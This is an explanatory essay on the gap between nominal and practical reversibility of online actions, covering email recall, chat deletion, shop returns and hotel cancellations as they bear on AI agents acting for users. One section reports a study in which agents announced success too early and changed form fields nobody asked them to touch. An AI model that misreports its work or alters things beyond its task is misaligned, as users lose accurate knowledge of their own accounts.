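# Nominal and practical reversibility of online actions, and when an AI agent should ask first

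## What it means to undo an online action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user through websites, apps or software tools. It can buy things, send mail, move files and change bookings. Many of these actions can be undone in some way. Shops accept returns, mail programs can recall a message, and file services keep deleted items for a while. These methods can all be called "undo", but some work much better than others, and whether an agent may act without asking first depends a good deal on how well the available method works.

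Suppose an agent orders the wrong jacket and emails a fee proposal to the wrong client. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and the mail program has a recall command. The user returns the jacket and gets a refund, losing the postage and the time it takes to walk to the post office. The recall command may well remove the email from the client's inbox, but if the client has already read it, they will still know what the user charges someone else.

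An action has *nominal reversibility* if there is a control, policy or legal right meant to undo it. It has *practical reversibility* if using the undo would leave everyone affected about where they were, with no more expense, delay or effort than the user accepts. Both the order and the email are nominally reversible, but only the order is practically reversible, and only because the postage is a small enough difference and this user doesn't mind paying it. Someone who needed the right jacket for a funeral on Friday would judge the same returns policy differently.

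The *undo window* is the time someone has to undo an action, which is 30 days for the jacket. The *remaining cost* is what the user or others still lose after the undo has worked. Even people who had no part in the mistake can lose something. The shop has to inspect and repack the jacket, and the client who should have received the proposal has had their fee revealed to a stranger. An *approval pause* is the point where an agent stops to ask the user before acting.

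### Undo as a command and undo as an aim

Software designers first worked on undo for people editing their own documents. In *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems*, Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984) modelled undo as movement along a list of commands. Commands that the user takes back go into a "pending script", from which the user can run them again. This account is nearly complete for one person editing one document, but it fits less well when several people share the document. Abowd and Dix (1992) addressed shared editing in *Giving undo attention*. They observed that formal models of undo had covered only single-user systems, and had dealt more with what undo does than with the help people need after an error.

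*Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) argues that an undo command returns to a previous state, but its purpose is to help the user recover from errors and so make the interface less risky. A command can restore a previous state without helping the user recover.

The examples come from Microsoft Word. In version 5.1, a user who accidentally deleted a passage and then switched to outline view found the undo command greyed out, although switching to page view didn't disable it. Version 6 fixed this and allowed up to 100 steps of undo, but that caused another problem. A user who undid too many steps and reached a blank page could restore the document with redo, unless they accidentally pressed the space bar first. Word counted that keystroke as a new edit and cleared the redo list, so the user lost the document.

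Dix and colleagues argued from such cases that people who trust an undo take more chances, so an undo that works 99% of the time will lead to some unrecoverable errors that more careful users would have avoided. They conceded that a 99% undo may still be better than none, and they reasoned from worked examples without measuring how often this happens. Their argument still applies directly to anyone who lets an agent act freely because an undo exists.

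### Restoration and compensation

An undo can work by *restoration*, which brings back the earlier state, or by *compensation*, which uses a second action, such as a refund or a correction, to make up for the first without erasing it. Database researchers worked out this distinction in the 1980s, largely because they wanted their systems to run faster.

A database transaction normally happens completely or not at all. To guarantee that, the system usually locks the records the transaction touches until it finishes, so a job that runs for hours holds up everyone else who needs those records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each transaction takes effect and releases its records as soon as it finishes. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction for each step that may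 need one (C1 for T1, and so on). The system guarantees that either all the steps run, or the first j steps run and their compensations then run in reverse order (T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1).

A saga might book a trip with three flights and a hotel. It reserves a seat on each flight, finds no hotel room, and cancels the seats one after another. If the first flight had 80 reservations before the saga added its own, and five more people have booked since, the flight now has 86. The cancellation has to subtract one and leave 85. Resetting the count to 80 would restore the earlier state exactly, but it would also drop the five later reservations.

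Compensation is sometimes better than restoration. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 database paper, aims to leave intact what other transactions have done on the basis of the mistaken one. The result may therefore differ from the state the database would have reached without the mistake. Some differences are trivial. For example, Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, points out that a bank that reverses a transfer leaves two transfers on record. Other differences cost money. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, current guidance for cloud developers, warns that cancelling a flight might not entitle the customer to a full refund. It also warns that compensation can itself fail and that a person must sometimes step in to finish it. It suggests offering the customer another hotel before cancelling any flights,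 and letting the customer choose.

Garcia-Molina and Salem thought compensation could cover quite a wide range of actions. After mailing a letter, the sender can mail a second one explaining the problem, and after printing a check, the issuer can send the bank a stop-payment message. They made an exception for a transaction that fires a missile.

Researchers who study AI agents disagree about how to classify a sent email, including one sent to the wrong address. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action reversible if a second action can exactly cancel its effect on the world, and compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can leave the world in a state acceptable under the user's revised instructions. It lists a sent email, followed by a correction, as compensable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a five-class scale and puts any intended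 delivery of content to outsiders in the irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

Neither rule handles every email correctly. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing for a client whose fee was disclosed. The test of Zhai and colleagues is too lenient in the second case because it is based only on whether the outcome meets the user's instructions, and the client gave none. Practical reversibility is stricter in this respect because it includes the effects on everyone.

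### When true restoration is possible

Waghmare and Sufi name three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person or agent undoing the change must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. The restoration must also happen before any outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

It is easy to overestimate how well an undo meets the first condition, because it can bring back everything in view and still miss something. When Waghmare and Sufi used Git, a program that tracks versions of files, to undo a commit (a saved version) made in the middle of merging two lines of work, the files came back but the markers of the unfinished merge did not. They also closed browser tabs that held half-written text and reopened them with the browser's own command. Text in a plain form field came back in the versions of Chromium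 and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor, which many sites use for composing posts, did not come back in any of the three. These were small tests on artificial drafts, so they don't estimate how often real drafts survive, but they do show that a command's name is weak evidence of what it will restore.

Knowing what a state was does not give someone the power to restore it. A bank statement shows what an account held before a transfer, but the customer cannot simply restore that balance. The bank can, but even then the third condition may fail. A developers' text on Safari Books Online describes a customer who deposits a bad check and applies for a loan before the bank discovers the problem. The loan officer sees the higher balance and approves the loan. When the bank reverses the deposit, the balance is correct again, but the loan still goes ahead.

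Even a successful restoration can erase later work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer then changed the same file, and the experimenters restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight trials, the same problem as with the seat count on the flight. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's change preserved the later work in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where the edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add protection of later work to the requirements for a defensible claim of restoration.

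Few purchases or messages could meet these conditions, since both involve an outsider from the start. Returning the jacket can only be compensation because the shop has already received the order and acted on it, yet the user ends up satisfied and the shop has a jacket to sell. The file rollback restored the earlier state byte for byte but erased somebody's work. Knowing whether an undo is restoration or compensation is therefore not enough to determine whether the action is practically reversible. It does help the person judging the action check for remaining problems, such as missing details and overwritten work after a restoration, or fees, delays and other people's knowledge after a compensation.

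### The four combinations

A nominally reversible action can be hard to reverse in practice, and an action with no official undo may still be easy to put right by some other route.

| | Practically reversible | Not practically reversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Nominally reversible** | The wrong jacket, returned in time for the price of postage | An email recalled after the wrong client has read it |
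| **Not nominally reversible** | An account deletion labelled "permanent", where the service quietly keeps the account for some weeks and will reopen it | The only copy of a photograph, deleted with no backup |

If the service's help pages promise a grace period, a policy for undoing the account deletion exists, so the case belongs in the top row and the button's label is misleading. The case belongs in the bottom row only if the service makes no such promise and support staff happen to be able to restore the account. An agent that reads only the button will treat both cases as final and ask the user an unnecessary question. If an agent makes the opposite error and assumes that a recall command will work, the user can lose a client.

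More ordinary examples of the bottom-left cell are probably more common. Dix and colleagues describe how people reverse many actions with other ordinary actions. For example, a user who has dragged an object to the wrong place can drag it back without an undo command. Preparation can also make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi changed a database through a tool that committed every update immediately, so the database's own rollback command could not undo the changes. They could still restore the old values because they had saved them beforehand.

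An action can also move to a different cell just because time passes. An email still waiting in the outbox is in the top left, and an hour after delivery it may be in the top right. The jacket leaves the top row on day 31 if the shop keeps to its policy.

### Why the difference grows when an agent acts

The undo options described so far work only if someone knows there is something to undo. A person who sends an email by hand will often notice the wrong name just as the message goes. A user who has delegated the email to an agent may be in a meeting when it is sent, and the undo window starts then, whether or not the user has noticed. Even a 30-day return window can be too short if the user doesn't learn that the agent bought a jacket until the card statement arrives.

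An agent's own report is not a reliable way to catch its errors. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out that users cannot verify what changed when the agent's account is the only evidence. They tested agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen on 36 tasks, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-sol, and checked whether the requested changes had happened and everything else had stayed as it was. An agent working straight from screenshots passed every check on 18 tasks, and one that wrote a plan first passed on 17. These agents often failed because they announced success too early or altered things nobody had asked them to touch, such as neighbouring fields in a form. Yang and colleagues' own system, which has a separate model inspect the screen afterwards, passed on 21 tasks and took about twice as long as the screenshot agent. A user of any of the three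 who relied on a message saying the task was done would quite often have been wrong about the state of their own accounts. An estimate of how reversible an agent's action is should therefore include the probability that someone notices an error in time, as well as the harm that would remain after undoing it.

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but the ones that remain will be no easier to undo. As Zhai and colleagues put it, a better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered. An agent may also have the authority to take an action but not to repair it. For example, a user might let it place orders but not open disputes or write to clients in their name, so the repair has to wait until the user finds out. Pausing for approval before acting avoids that wait but interrupts the user. A pause before the fee proposal went out would have shown the recipient's name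 to the one person likely to recognise that it was wrong.

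## Unsending messages and deleting posts

Mail and chat programs use words like "undo" and "unsend" for three different mechanisms. Gmail holds a message for a few seconds so the user can cancel it. Outlook can send the recipient's mail system a request to remove a message that has already arrived. Chat apps such as iMessage, WhatsApp and Slack delete a message from a conversation that other people may already have open. Only the delay prevents the message from arriving. Recall and deletion start after delivery, so their results depend on what the recipients and their devices have already done with the message.

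A command's name is a poor guide to how it works. Undo Send in Gmail stops a message before it goes out, but in iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it removes a message from the recipient's phone. An agent that expects the two to work the same way will be wrong. Slack, a workplace chat service, lets people unsend a message with Ctrl+Z, the shortcut for undoing typing in a document, although the message is already in the channel and colleagues may be looking at it.

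### A delay before sending

When a user clicks Send, Gmail shows "Message sent" and an Undo button before it actually sends the message. The Undo feature works by briefly delaying sending, as Beloit College explains to its Gmail users. A user who clicks Undo during the delay can correct or discard the message. Otherwise, Gmail sends it when the delay ends. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists the available delays as 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Outlook.com, Microsoft's mail service for personal accounts, has a similar option of up to 30 seconds.

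A cancelled message never reaches the recipient's mail server, so the recipient gets no notification and no backup holds a copy. Cancellation is therefore an exact restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, which recall or deletion after delivery cannot be.

Once the delay ends, the sender can no longer undo the message. According to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, Gmail users then have no other way to recall it, and Microsoft describes a message sent from Outlook.com as "out of your control". A thirty-second delay is little help to someone who has left their mail to an agent. The "Message sent" notice may make things worse, because an agent working from screenshots can take it as proof that the task is done and move on while it could still stop the message. Scheduled sending works the same way but with a longer window, and Engadget's *WhatsApp is finally offering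 scheduled messages* describes a version in which the sender can delete a waiting message until it is sent.

### A recall request to the recipient's mail system

Recall works for Outlook accounts that an employer or school runs on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. According to Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), when the sender opens the sent message and chooses Recall This Message, Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient. Exchange Online intercepts the recall message and permanently deletes the original from each mailbox. The original disappears from the recipient's mail program the next time it synchronises with the server. The sender usually gets a link to a status report within 30 seconds. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, Exchange keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

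Exchange Online's recall window is far longer than Gmail's undo window. Recall at first had no age limit. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced one, which administrators can set from 5 minutes to 10 years, with a default of 365 days. A sender can therefore remove an email months after the recipient has read it, answered it and acted on it.

Microsoft reported an average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version of recall (the text of the same announcement puts the older figure at about 50%), based on several months of use by its own employees. Microsoft attributes the improvement partly to the newer version's ability to recall messages that the recipient has already read, which the older version could not do. A recall that deletes an email an hour after the recipient read it therefore counts as a success, so the 90% figure estimates how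 often recall removes a message from a mailbox, not the chance that the message went unread.

Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, written for administrators, says that recall covers read messages unless an administrator has turned that off. Microsoft's support page for Outlook users and the dialog box in Outlook still say that only unopened messages can be recalled. An agent that relied on the support page would give up on a recall that could have worked.

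Recall also misses some copies. It removes a copy that a mailbox forwarded automatically to another mailbox in the same organisation, but it cannot remove one forwarded automatically outside the organisation, or one that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule. If the recipient's mailbox is on legal hold, meaning the organisation must preserve its contents for a possible court case, the recalled message still appears in eDiscovery, the search lawyers run over such records.

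For a long time, the most serious limit on recall was that it worked only within an organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that people send a great deal of email to outsiders, who are often the people the sender did not want to have the information. Microsoft began rolling out recall between organisations in August 2026. According to its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), the feature is off by default and works only if the receiving organisation switches it on and puts the sender's organisation on an allow list.

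Recalling the fee proposal sent to the wrong client would therefore require that the client's administrators had already allowed the user's company to delete mail from their staff's mailboxes. Two branches of one corporate group might well agree to that, but a client who negotiates fees with the sender has little reason to.

An agent may also find it hard to check whether a recall worked. Administrators can look up a recall in Exchange's message trace, a log of what happened to each message, but the status there is "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because Exchange discards the recall message either way. The actual result is in a separate detail field. One natural way to set up an agent is to have it send from a shared or delegated mailbox, but people who send from these mailboxes can recall a message and cannot open the status report.

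### Deletion after delivery

Chat apps usually deliver a message at once and offer to delete it afterwards. An iMessage sender has 2 minutes to unsend a message, according to Apple's *Unsend or edit a message on Mac*. The message disappears from the recipient's device if it runs iOS 16, macOS 13 or later, and a note in both people's conversations says that the sender unsent it. On older systems the message stays, and Apple warns the sender that the recipient may still see it. Apple's Messages app also shows ordinary text messages (SMS, MMS and RCS), which nobody can unsend. An agent using the app therefore needs to know which kind of message it sent to tell whether it can unsend it.

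WhatsApp's time limit for deleting a sent message was seven minutes when the feature launched (MacRumors, 2017). WhatsApp later extended it to a little over an hour, and then to two days and 12 hours, as Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* reported. Gulf News' *WhatsApp lets you delete a message on Web* also gives 60 hours as the current limit. The longer limit helps a user who only discovers an agent's mistake the next day, but by then everyone in the chat has had more time to read the message. Almost all of the 60 hours therefore improve nominal reversibility much more than practical reversibility.

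A WhatsApp deletion can also fail. In 2017 WhatsApp warned that recipients might see a message before it was deleted, or if the deletion did not succeed. One cause at the time was that some recipients had versions of WhatsApp too old to carry out the deletion (Android Police, 2017).

WhatsApp's delete options can also differ between devices on the same account. Each linked phone or computer keeps its own copy of the chats and determines separately which options to show, so a phone with a wrong clock may show only "Delete for me" while the web version still shows "Delete for everyone". An agent that picks the first "delete" option it sees may remove the mistaken message for the user but leave it visible to everyone else.

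On Slack, users can unsend a message for 15 seconds, and only on a desktop computer. According to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, they must also have stayed in the conversation and not started typing another message. Unsending removes the message from the channel and returns its text and files to the typing box. This looks much like undoing a send in Gmail, except that the Slack message had already been posted. An agent that posts an update and goes straight on to its next task loses this option even within the 15 seconds, because it has left the conversation.

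Slack users can still delete a message later, and the help page gives no time limit, but they need permission. Slack's *Manage permissions for message editing and deletion* explains that a workspace's owners choose which roles may delete their own messages, and the same setting controls unsending. An agent's account might therefore be able to post messages but not unsend or delete them. Slack also warns that deletion is permanent, so an agent that deletes the wrong message while trying to correct a mistake can't restore it.

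| Service | What the undo does | Undo window | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Stops the message before it leaves | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing on the recipient's side |
| Outlook (work or school) | Deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox | 365 days by default | What people have read, manual forwards, copies on legal hold |
| iMessage | Deletes the message from newer Apple devices | 2 minutes | A note in the chat, and the original on older devices |
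| WhatsApp | Deletes the message from the chat | 60 hours | A deletion note, saved photos and videos, backups |
| Slack | Deletes the message from the channel | 15 seconds to unsend, no stated limit to delete | What people have read or copied |

*Exploring user perceptions of deletion in mobile instant messaging applications* (Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues, 2020) compared the deletion features of 17 popular messengers and found that they differed widely, so experience with one app is not much help in predicting how deletion works in another. Someone judging whether an agent can take a message back needs to know the service, the type of account and often the recipient's software.

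### What one deleted message leaves behind

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell some friends about a surprise party for Maria. The agent posts "Maria's surprise party is on Saturday at seven" in a WhatsApp group that includes Maria. The user notices four minutes later and deletes the message for everyone.

Maria's phone probably showed the sender's name and the text on its lock screen when the message arrived, unless she has turned previews off. She could have read the whole message without opening WhatsApp, so the lack of a read receipt is weak evidence that she missed it. Some phones also keep a log of past notifications, which Bitdefender lists among the things that deleting a WhatsApp message cannot erase, along with screenshots, downloaded files and backups.

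A deleted message may survive in email, because many workplace services email people about messages or comments they have missed, sometimes with the text included. If the agent had announced the party in such a service, a colleague who was offline might have the announcement in their inbox, where the chat service can't delete it. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025), in *From Interaction to Impact*, ran workshops in which 12 specialists discussed the effects of actions that agents take in mobile apps. The group had started with three levels of reversibility and decided that these were too crude, partly because reversing an action can leave notifications or confirmation emails behind. They also noted that other people may receive sensitive information that cannot be "unseen".

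When Maria opens the group, she finds "This message was deleted" where the announcement was. Price (2017), in *Now WhatsApp Allows You to Delete Messages*, thought such a notice would show the recipient that the sender had something to hide. In most conversations, people will assume a typo and scroll past. But in a group of close friends a few days before somebody's birthday, the notice could make her ask what the message said, and someone who read it might tell her.

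One of the friends may also have copied the announcement into another chat to organise a present, and deleting the original would not remove that copy. If the agent had attached a picture of the invitation, a friend whose iPhone saves WhatsApp pictures automatically would still have it in their photo library.

Whether a backup includes a deleted message depends mostly on how long the message existed before it was deleted. Which? describes WhatsApp's automatic backups as daily, weekly or monthly, so a message that existed for four minutes will probably have missed them. If the user had deleted it at the end of the 60-hour window, a daily backup would have run at least twice. Nobody in this example is likely to search a backup for a party invitation, but people do search old backups in divorces, workplace disputes and criminal investigations.

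Deleting the message after four minutes may well have saved the surprise, but that depends on whether Maria had already seen it. The user can't find out without giving the party away. So however reliably the app removes the text, the user can only guess whether deleting it worked.

### Public posts

Someone who posts publicly does not know who has seen the post, whereas the sender of a message at least knows who was in the chat. Views also come quickly. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly collected the view counts that Twitter (now X) attached to its posts for *The Half-Life of a Tweet*. On average, views came in fastest 72 seconds after posting. The median tweet reached half of its views in about 80 minutes, and after 24 hours about 95% of tweets were getting no meaningful number of new views.

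Deleting a typical tweet after 80 minutes therefore prevents about half of its views, and deleting it the next day prevents hardly any. These figures come from a preliminary analysis of one platform, and they count how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people read it. They also describe ordinary posts, whereas a post that a popular account shares on the second day can gain most of its audience then, and people may keep finding a forum answer or product review through search for years.

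Some copies remain after the original is deleted. A reader can take a screenshot, quote the words in a new post, or save the page in a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Search engines may keep showing a title and a few lines of text until they next visit the page. The author can ask a search engine or an archive to remove its copy, but this takes time and may not succeed. The author usually doesn't know whether anyone has taken a screenshot.

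Other people's replies can also reveal what a deleted post said. *Forgetting in Social Media* (Mondal, Messias and colleagues, 2016) found that more than 28% of public tweets from six years earlier were no longer accessible, because users had deleted them, closed their accounts or made the accounts private. Replies from other users often remained, though, and could reveal a significant amount about the missing tweets. For example, the reply "sorry to hear you lost your job" reveals roughly what the deleted tweet said.

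Outsiders can copy posts on a very large scale before their authors delete them. In *Tweets Are Forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) followed about 292,000 Twitter users for one week and collected 1.6 million tweets that those users deleted. The deleted tweets differed from the ones that stayed up in the software used to post them, how conversational they were, their emotional vocabulary and the day of the week, but the researchers found no substantial differences in the other features they could analyse. They could examine the deleted tweets only because they had saved them before the deletion, and anyone else collecting tweets at the time could have done the same.

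People who delete posts seem to know that the deletion itself can attract attention. Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2022), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, surveyed 191 people. More than 80% had deleted at least one social media post, and they estimated that, on average, about 35% of their deletions came more than a week after posting. Their most common reason was that the post was no longer relevant, but most of them believed that a deletion is a sign the post contained something damaging to its owner. These are self-reports from a fairly small sample, so the percentages are rough. Still, if an agent deletes its own post because it gave a wrong date, a follower who notices may assume the post contained something worse.

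### Undos that send a second notification

Some actions, such as sending calendar invitations, exist mainly to notify people, and undoing them notifies the same people again. Calendar programs from different companies exchange invitations through a common standard, iTIP. To cancel a meeting under iTIP, an organiser sends every guest a second message that marks it as cancelled.

Suppose an agent invites 40 people to a meeting on the wrong day. If it cancels the meeting and creates a new one, the guests receive 120 messages: 40 invitations, 40 cancellations and 40 new invitations. If it moves the existing meeting to the right day, they receive 80. Some calendar programs let the organiser skip the notice, but guests on other systems may then keep the wrong meeting in their diaries and might turn up for it. The calendar looks correct whichever method the agent uses, but the mistake still takes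 up the time of 40 people who had nothing to do with it.

Deleting a comment from a shared document has a similar limit, because the service will often email the owner, or anyone the comment mentions by name, as soon as the comment appears. If an agent posts a blunt comment on a colleague's draft and then deletes the comment, the colleague may still have it in their inbox. Posting a politer version can send another email, and the colleague can then compare the two.

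Editing a chat message can also add to the disturbance. iMessage allows up to five edits within 15 minutes. On newer devices, either person can tap "Edited" to see the earlier versions, so an edit can correct a fact without hiding the original. On an older device, the recipient gets a new message for each edit, starting with "Edited to" and quoting the new text. An agent that fixes one typo at a time could send that recipient five extra messages.

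Removing a message silently can also confuse recipients. Exchange originally removed recalled emails without telling them, and Microsoft found that this puzzled people who had read a message and then could not find it. In 2024 it let administrators choose to notify recipients by email, either about every recalled message or only about those they had already read. These notices are off by default. When they are on, recalling an email sent to 200 colleagues can send all 200 a new one, including people who would have deleted the first unread.

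Small mistakes in a message are therefore often better left alone. A misspelt word in an invitation to 40 people does less harm than notifying all of them of the correction. An agent that assumes undoing an action never does harm is likely to send the correction anyway.

### When deletion still helps

Deletion can only prevent future viewing, so it is most useful when few people have seen the message or when each further reader adds to the harm. Both are true of a public post that has just revealed someone's home address. Ten people may see it in the first minute, and most of them will do nothing with it. Thousands might see it over the following day, and the chance that one of them is dangerous rises with the number. Deleting the post within a few minutes removes most of that risk.

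The fee proposal is different because nearly all of the harm comes from one reader, the client. Deleting it can still help a little after the client has read it, because a client who remembers a lower fee but no longer has the document will find it harder to quote.

The chance of unsending a message before anyone reads it depends partly on when and where it was sent. An email that reaches a colleague's mailbox at three in the morning may stay unread for hours, so a recall has a real chance of working. The chance is much lower for a message sent to a busy group chat at lunchtime. Read receipts and view counts give some indication of whether a message has been read, but people can also read a message in a lock-screen preview without opening it.

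Sometimes people need new information more than they need the old message deleted. If an agent has told a team that a meeting starts at three when it starts at two, deleting the message leaves everyone who read it with the wrong time and removes the text that might have prompted them to check. A short correction works better, even though it interrupts people again. A password posted in a shared channel is worth deleting at once, but the owner still has to change it, because anyone who copied it can use it until then.

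## Cancelling or returning an order under the seller's terms

Most online shops publish terms for cancelling and returning orders, and the terms depend on how far the order has progressed. A buyer who cancels a camera order after ten minutes usually loses nothing, but returning the same camera after opening the box can cost more than a hundred dollars. The seller's terms apply alongside any legal right to withdraw, and a buyer who can't get a refund may be able to dispute the card payment.

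In March 2026, Target, a large US retailer, changed its terms to cover AI agents that shop for its customers. Once a customer has authorised an agent, Target considers the agent's purchases "transactions authorized by you". Thubron reported in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a company spokesperson, customers can return these purchases under the standard policy. A user whose agent orders the wrong thing is therefore in the same position as someone who ordered it by hand.

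### From checkout to an opened box

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular camera, but it orders a similar model for $900. If the camera comes from Amazon's own stock in the US, the user can cancel until the order enters the shipping process, according to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*. A user who cancels by then loses nothing unless the price of the right camera has since gone up. The button is labelled "Request cancellation", and Amazon confirms the cancellation by email, so the agent doesn't know that the order has stopped until it sees the email.

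Other companies sell many of the goods on Amazon, and they have more say over cancellations. Buyers in the US can typically cancel these orders within one business day. In the UK, buyers can cancel without the seller's approval for only 30 minutes, according to Amazon's *Order cancellations* page for sellers. After that, they can ask to cancel, and the seller decides.

Once a third-party seller has started preparing an order, cancelling it requires the seller's approval in the US too. For items Amazon sells itself, the deadline depends on the order's progress in the warehouse, so an agent can't know in advance how long it has. On Amazon's UK site, cancelling one item in a multi-item set cancels everything in the set that hasn't shipped, so an agent that tries to drop one wrong lens from a camera bundle may lose the whole bundle.

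After an order is dispatched, cancelling it can at best get the parcel sent back. Amazon's UK customers can still cancel a delivery if Amazon's own drivers are bringing it. If another carrier has it, they can't, and Amazon suggests refusing the parcel at the door or returning it later. The agent can do neither by itself, because someone has to refuse the parcel in person or pack it up.

Once the camera has arrived, the user has to return it to undo the order, and the time allowed varies widely between shops. Deloitte's *Return Services Offered by Global Retail Companies Research* (2024) found a median of 30 days. Best Buy's *Returns and Exchanges*, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from delivery for most products, 60 days for customers with a paid membership, and 14 days for phones and other devices that need activating. An agent that assumed 30 days would place Best Buy's standard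 deadline about two weeks too late. If the user returns the camera in time with the box still sealed, Best Buy charges no restocking fee and provides a free postage label. It may refuse an item that is damaged or missing major contents.

Opening the box can also reduce the refund or rule out a return. Best Buy keeps 15% of the price of an opened digital camera, or $135 on a $900 model (Money Talks News, *Best Buy Can Keep 15% of Your Refund on Some Gifts*, 2026). The fee doesn't apply to purchases in eight states, including Ohio and Colorado. Best Buy takes back LEGO sets and ink cartridges only if they are sealed, and it will only exchange an opened film or video game for another copy of the same title. This is a problem for someone who has left the shopping to an agent, because people often discover they have the wrong item by opening the box.

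A few products have no return period. Best Buy's list of these includes personalised orders, gift cards, trading cards, electric bikes and most digital content. An agent that buys a game download for the wrong console can't return it, even though Best Buy's main returns page advertises a 15-day return period.

### What a successful return still costs

Many shops deduct a flat fee for returns by post. ConsumerAffairs' *Buy online, return in-store* lists fees of $11.99 at T.J.Maxx, $9.99 plus tax at Macy's for customers outside its loyalty programme, $7 plus tax at UNIQLO and $5.99 at H&M. Returning eligible items to a store is often free. A flat fee matters most on cheap goods. Someone who posts a $15 shirt back to T.J.Maxx gets about $3, and might decide to keep the shirt. ConsumerAffairs also reports that 36% of consumers say they won't return an item if there is a fee, so buyers often don't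 use a return option they have.

The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), which has the best recent figures on how many shops charge for returns, found that 72% of the merchants surveyed charged for at least one way of returning goods, up from 66% in 2024. The federation, a US trade body, ran the survey with Happy Returns, a company that sells returns services. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 358 people who work in e-commerce at US merchants with revenue of at least $500 million, and 2,006 consumers who had returned an online purchase in the past year.

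The report describes the 72% both as the share of merchants that started charging in the past 12 months and as the share that now charge. The second reading is more plausible, because 66% and 72% could hardly have started charging in consecutive years unless many merchants were adding a second or third fee. A merchant that charges for postal returns may still accept free returns in its stores, so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of returns cost money. The survey left out smaller shops, whose terms may be quite different.

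The merchants estimated that customers would return 15.8% of all sales in 2025 and 19.3% of online sales. Returns are therefore routine, and an agent's mistaken order will go through a process that shops run every day. The rates don't show how often a return fails, though, because they leave out everyone who missed the deadline or decided that the fee wasn't worth paying. They are also the merchants' own estimates. The federation put the value of returned goods at $849.9 billion for 2025, while an Appriss Retail benchmark cited by Money Talks News put it at $706 billion.

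Some refunds come as store credit, and some don't restore discounts. If a customer has no receipt, Kohl's, a US department store chain, looks for a record of the purchase. If it finds none, it gives store credit at the item's lowest sale price over the previous 13 weeks, according to Money Talks News. A user whose agent ordered through an email address they never check could easily end up in this position. Amazon doesn't refund promotional certificates, so a discount the agent used on the wrong item is lost. At Best Buy, customers who got a discount or a free item for buying several things together lose that benefit unless they return everything.

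Returning a gift can also alert the person who gave it. When someone returns a gift to Best Buy by post, the shop credits the giver and notifies them by email, whereas a recipient who returns it to a store gets store credit. An agent that chooses the postal option because it looks easier would let the giver know that the user returned the gift.

A buyer who misses the deadline may still be able to return the item, but Amazon may charge 20% of the price if it is up to 30 days late and 100% after that. Returning the $900 camera one day late could cost $180. Damage, missing parts or obvious signs of use can cost up to half the price.

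These losses add up. Suppose the user bought the wrong camera for $900 from Best Buy in Texas, opened it and posted it back. The restocking fee is $135. The camera they wanted was on sale for $850 on the day of the mistake and now costs $950, so they lose another $100. Best Buy takes 7 to 10 business days to process a return after the parcel arrives, and the bank may need up to 10 more days. If the user buys the second camera straight away, they have paid $1,850 for two cameras and may wait more than three weeks for a $765 refund. They also have to pack the parcel, print the label and take it to a drop-off point. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 82% of shoppers thought a return should take no more than ten minutes, but the survey didn't measure how long returns take.

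### Bookings that cost more to cancel as the date approaches

A shop's return period usually starts at delivery, whereas a hotel's free cancellation deadline is usually a set time before arrival, because the hotel has less time to resell the room as arrival approaches. An agent can therefore book a room after the free cancellation deadline has already passed.

For example, a guest books a $600 hotel stay that starts on 15 April. The hotel refunds the full price if the guest cancels at least 30 days before arrival, half if they cancel at least 7 days before, and nothing after that.

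| When the user cancels | Days before arrival | Refund | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 March | 30 or more | $600 | $0 |
| 17 March to 8 April | 7 to 29 | $300 | $300 |
| From 9 April | 6 or fewer | $0 | $600 |

If the agent books the wrong hotel on 1 March, the user can cancel until 16 March without losing anything. Cancelling a day later costs $300. If the agent books it on 1 April, the user can't get back more than $300, even by cancelling within a minute, and if it books on 10 April, they can't get anything back. The hotel could truthfully advertise "free cancellation" in all three cases, so an agent has to compare the deadline with today's date, ideally accounting for the hotel's time zone. The refund covers only the room, so a user who has bought flights for the stay may still lose the money spent on them.

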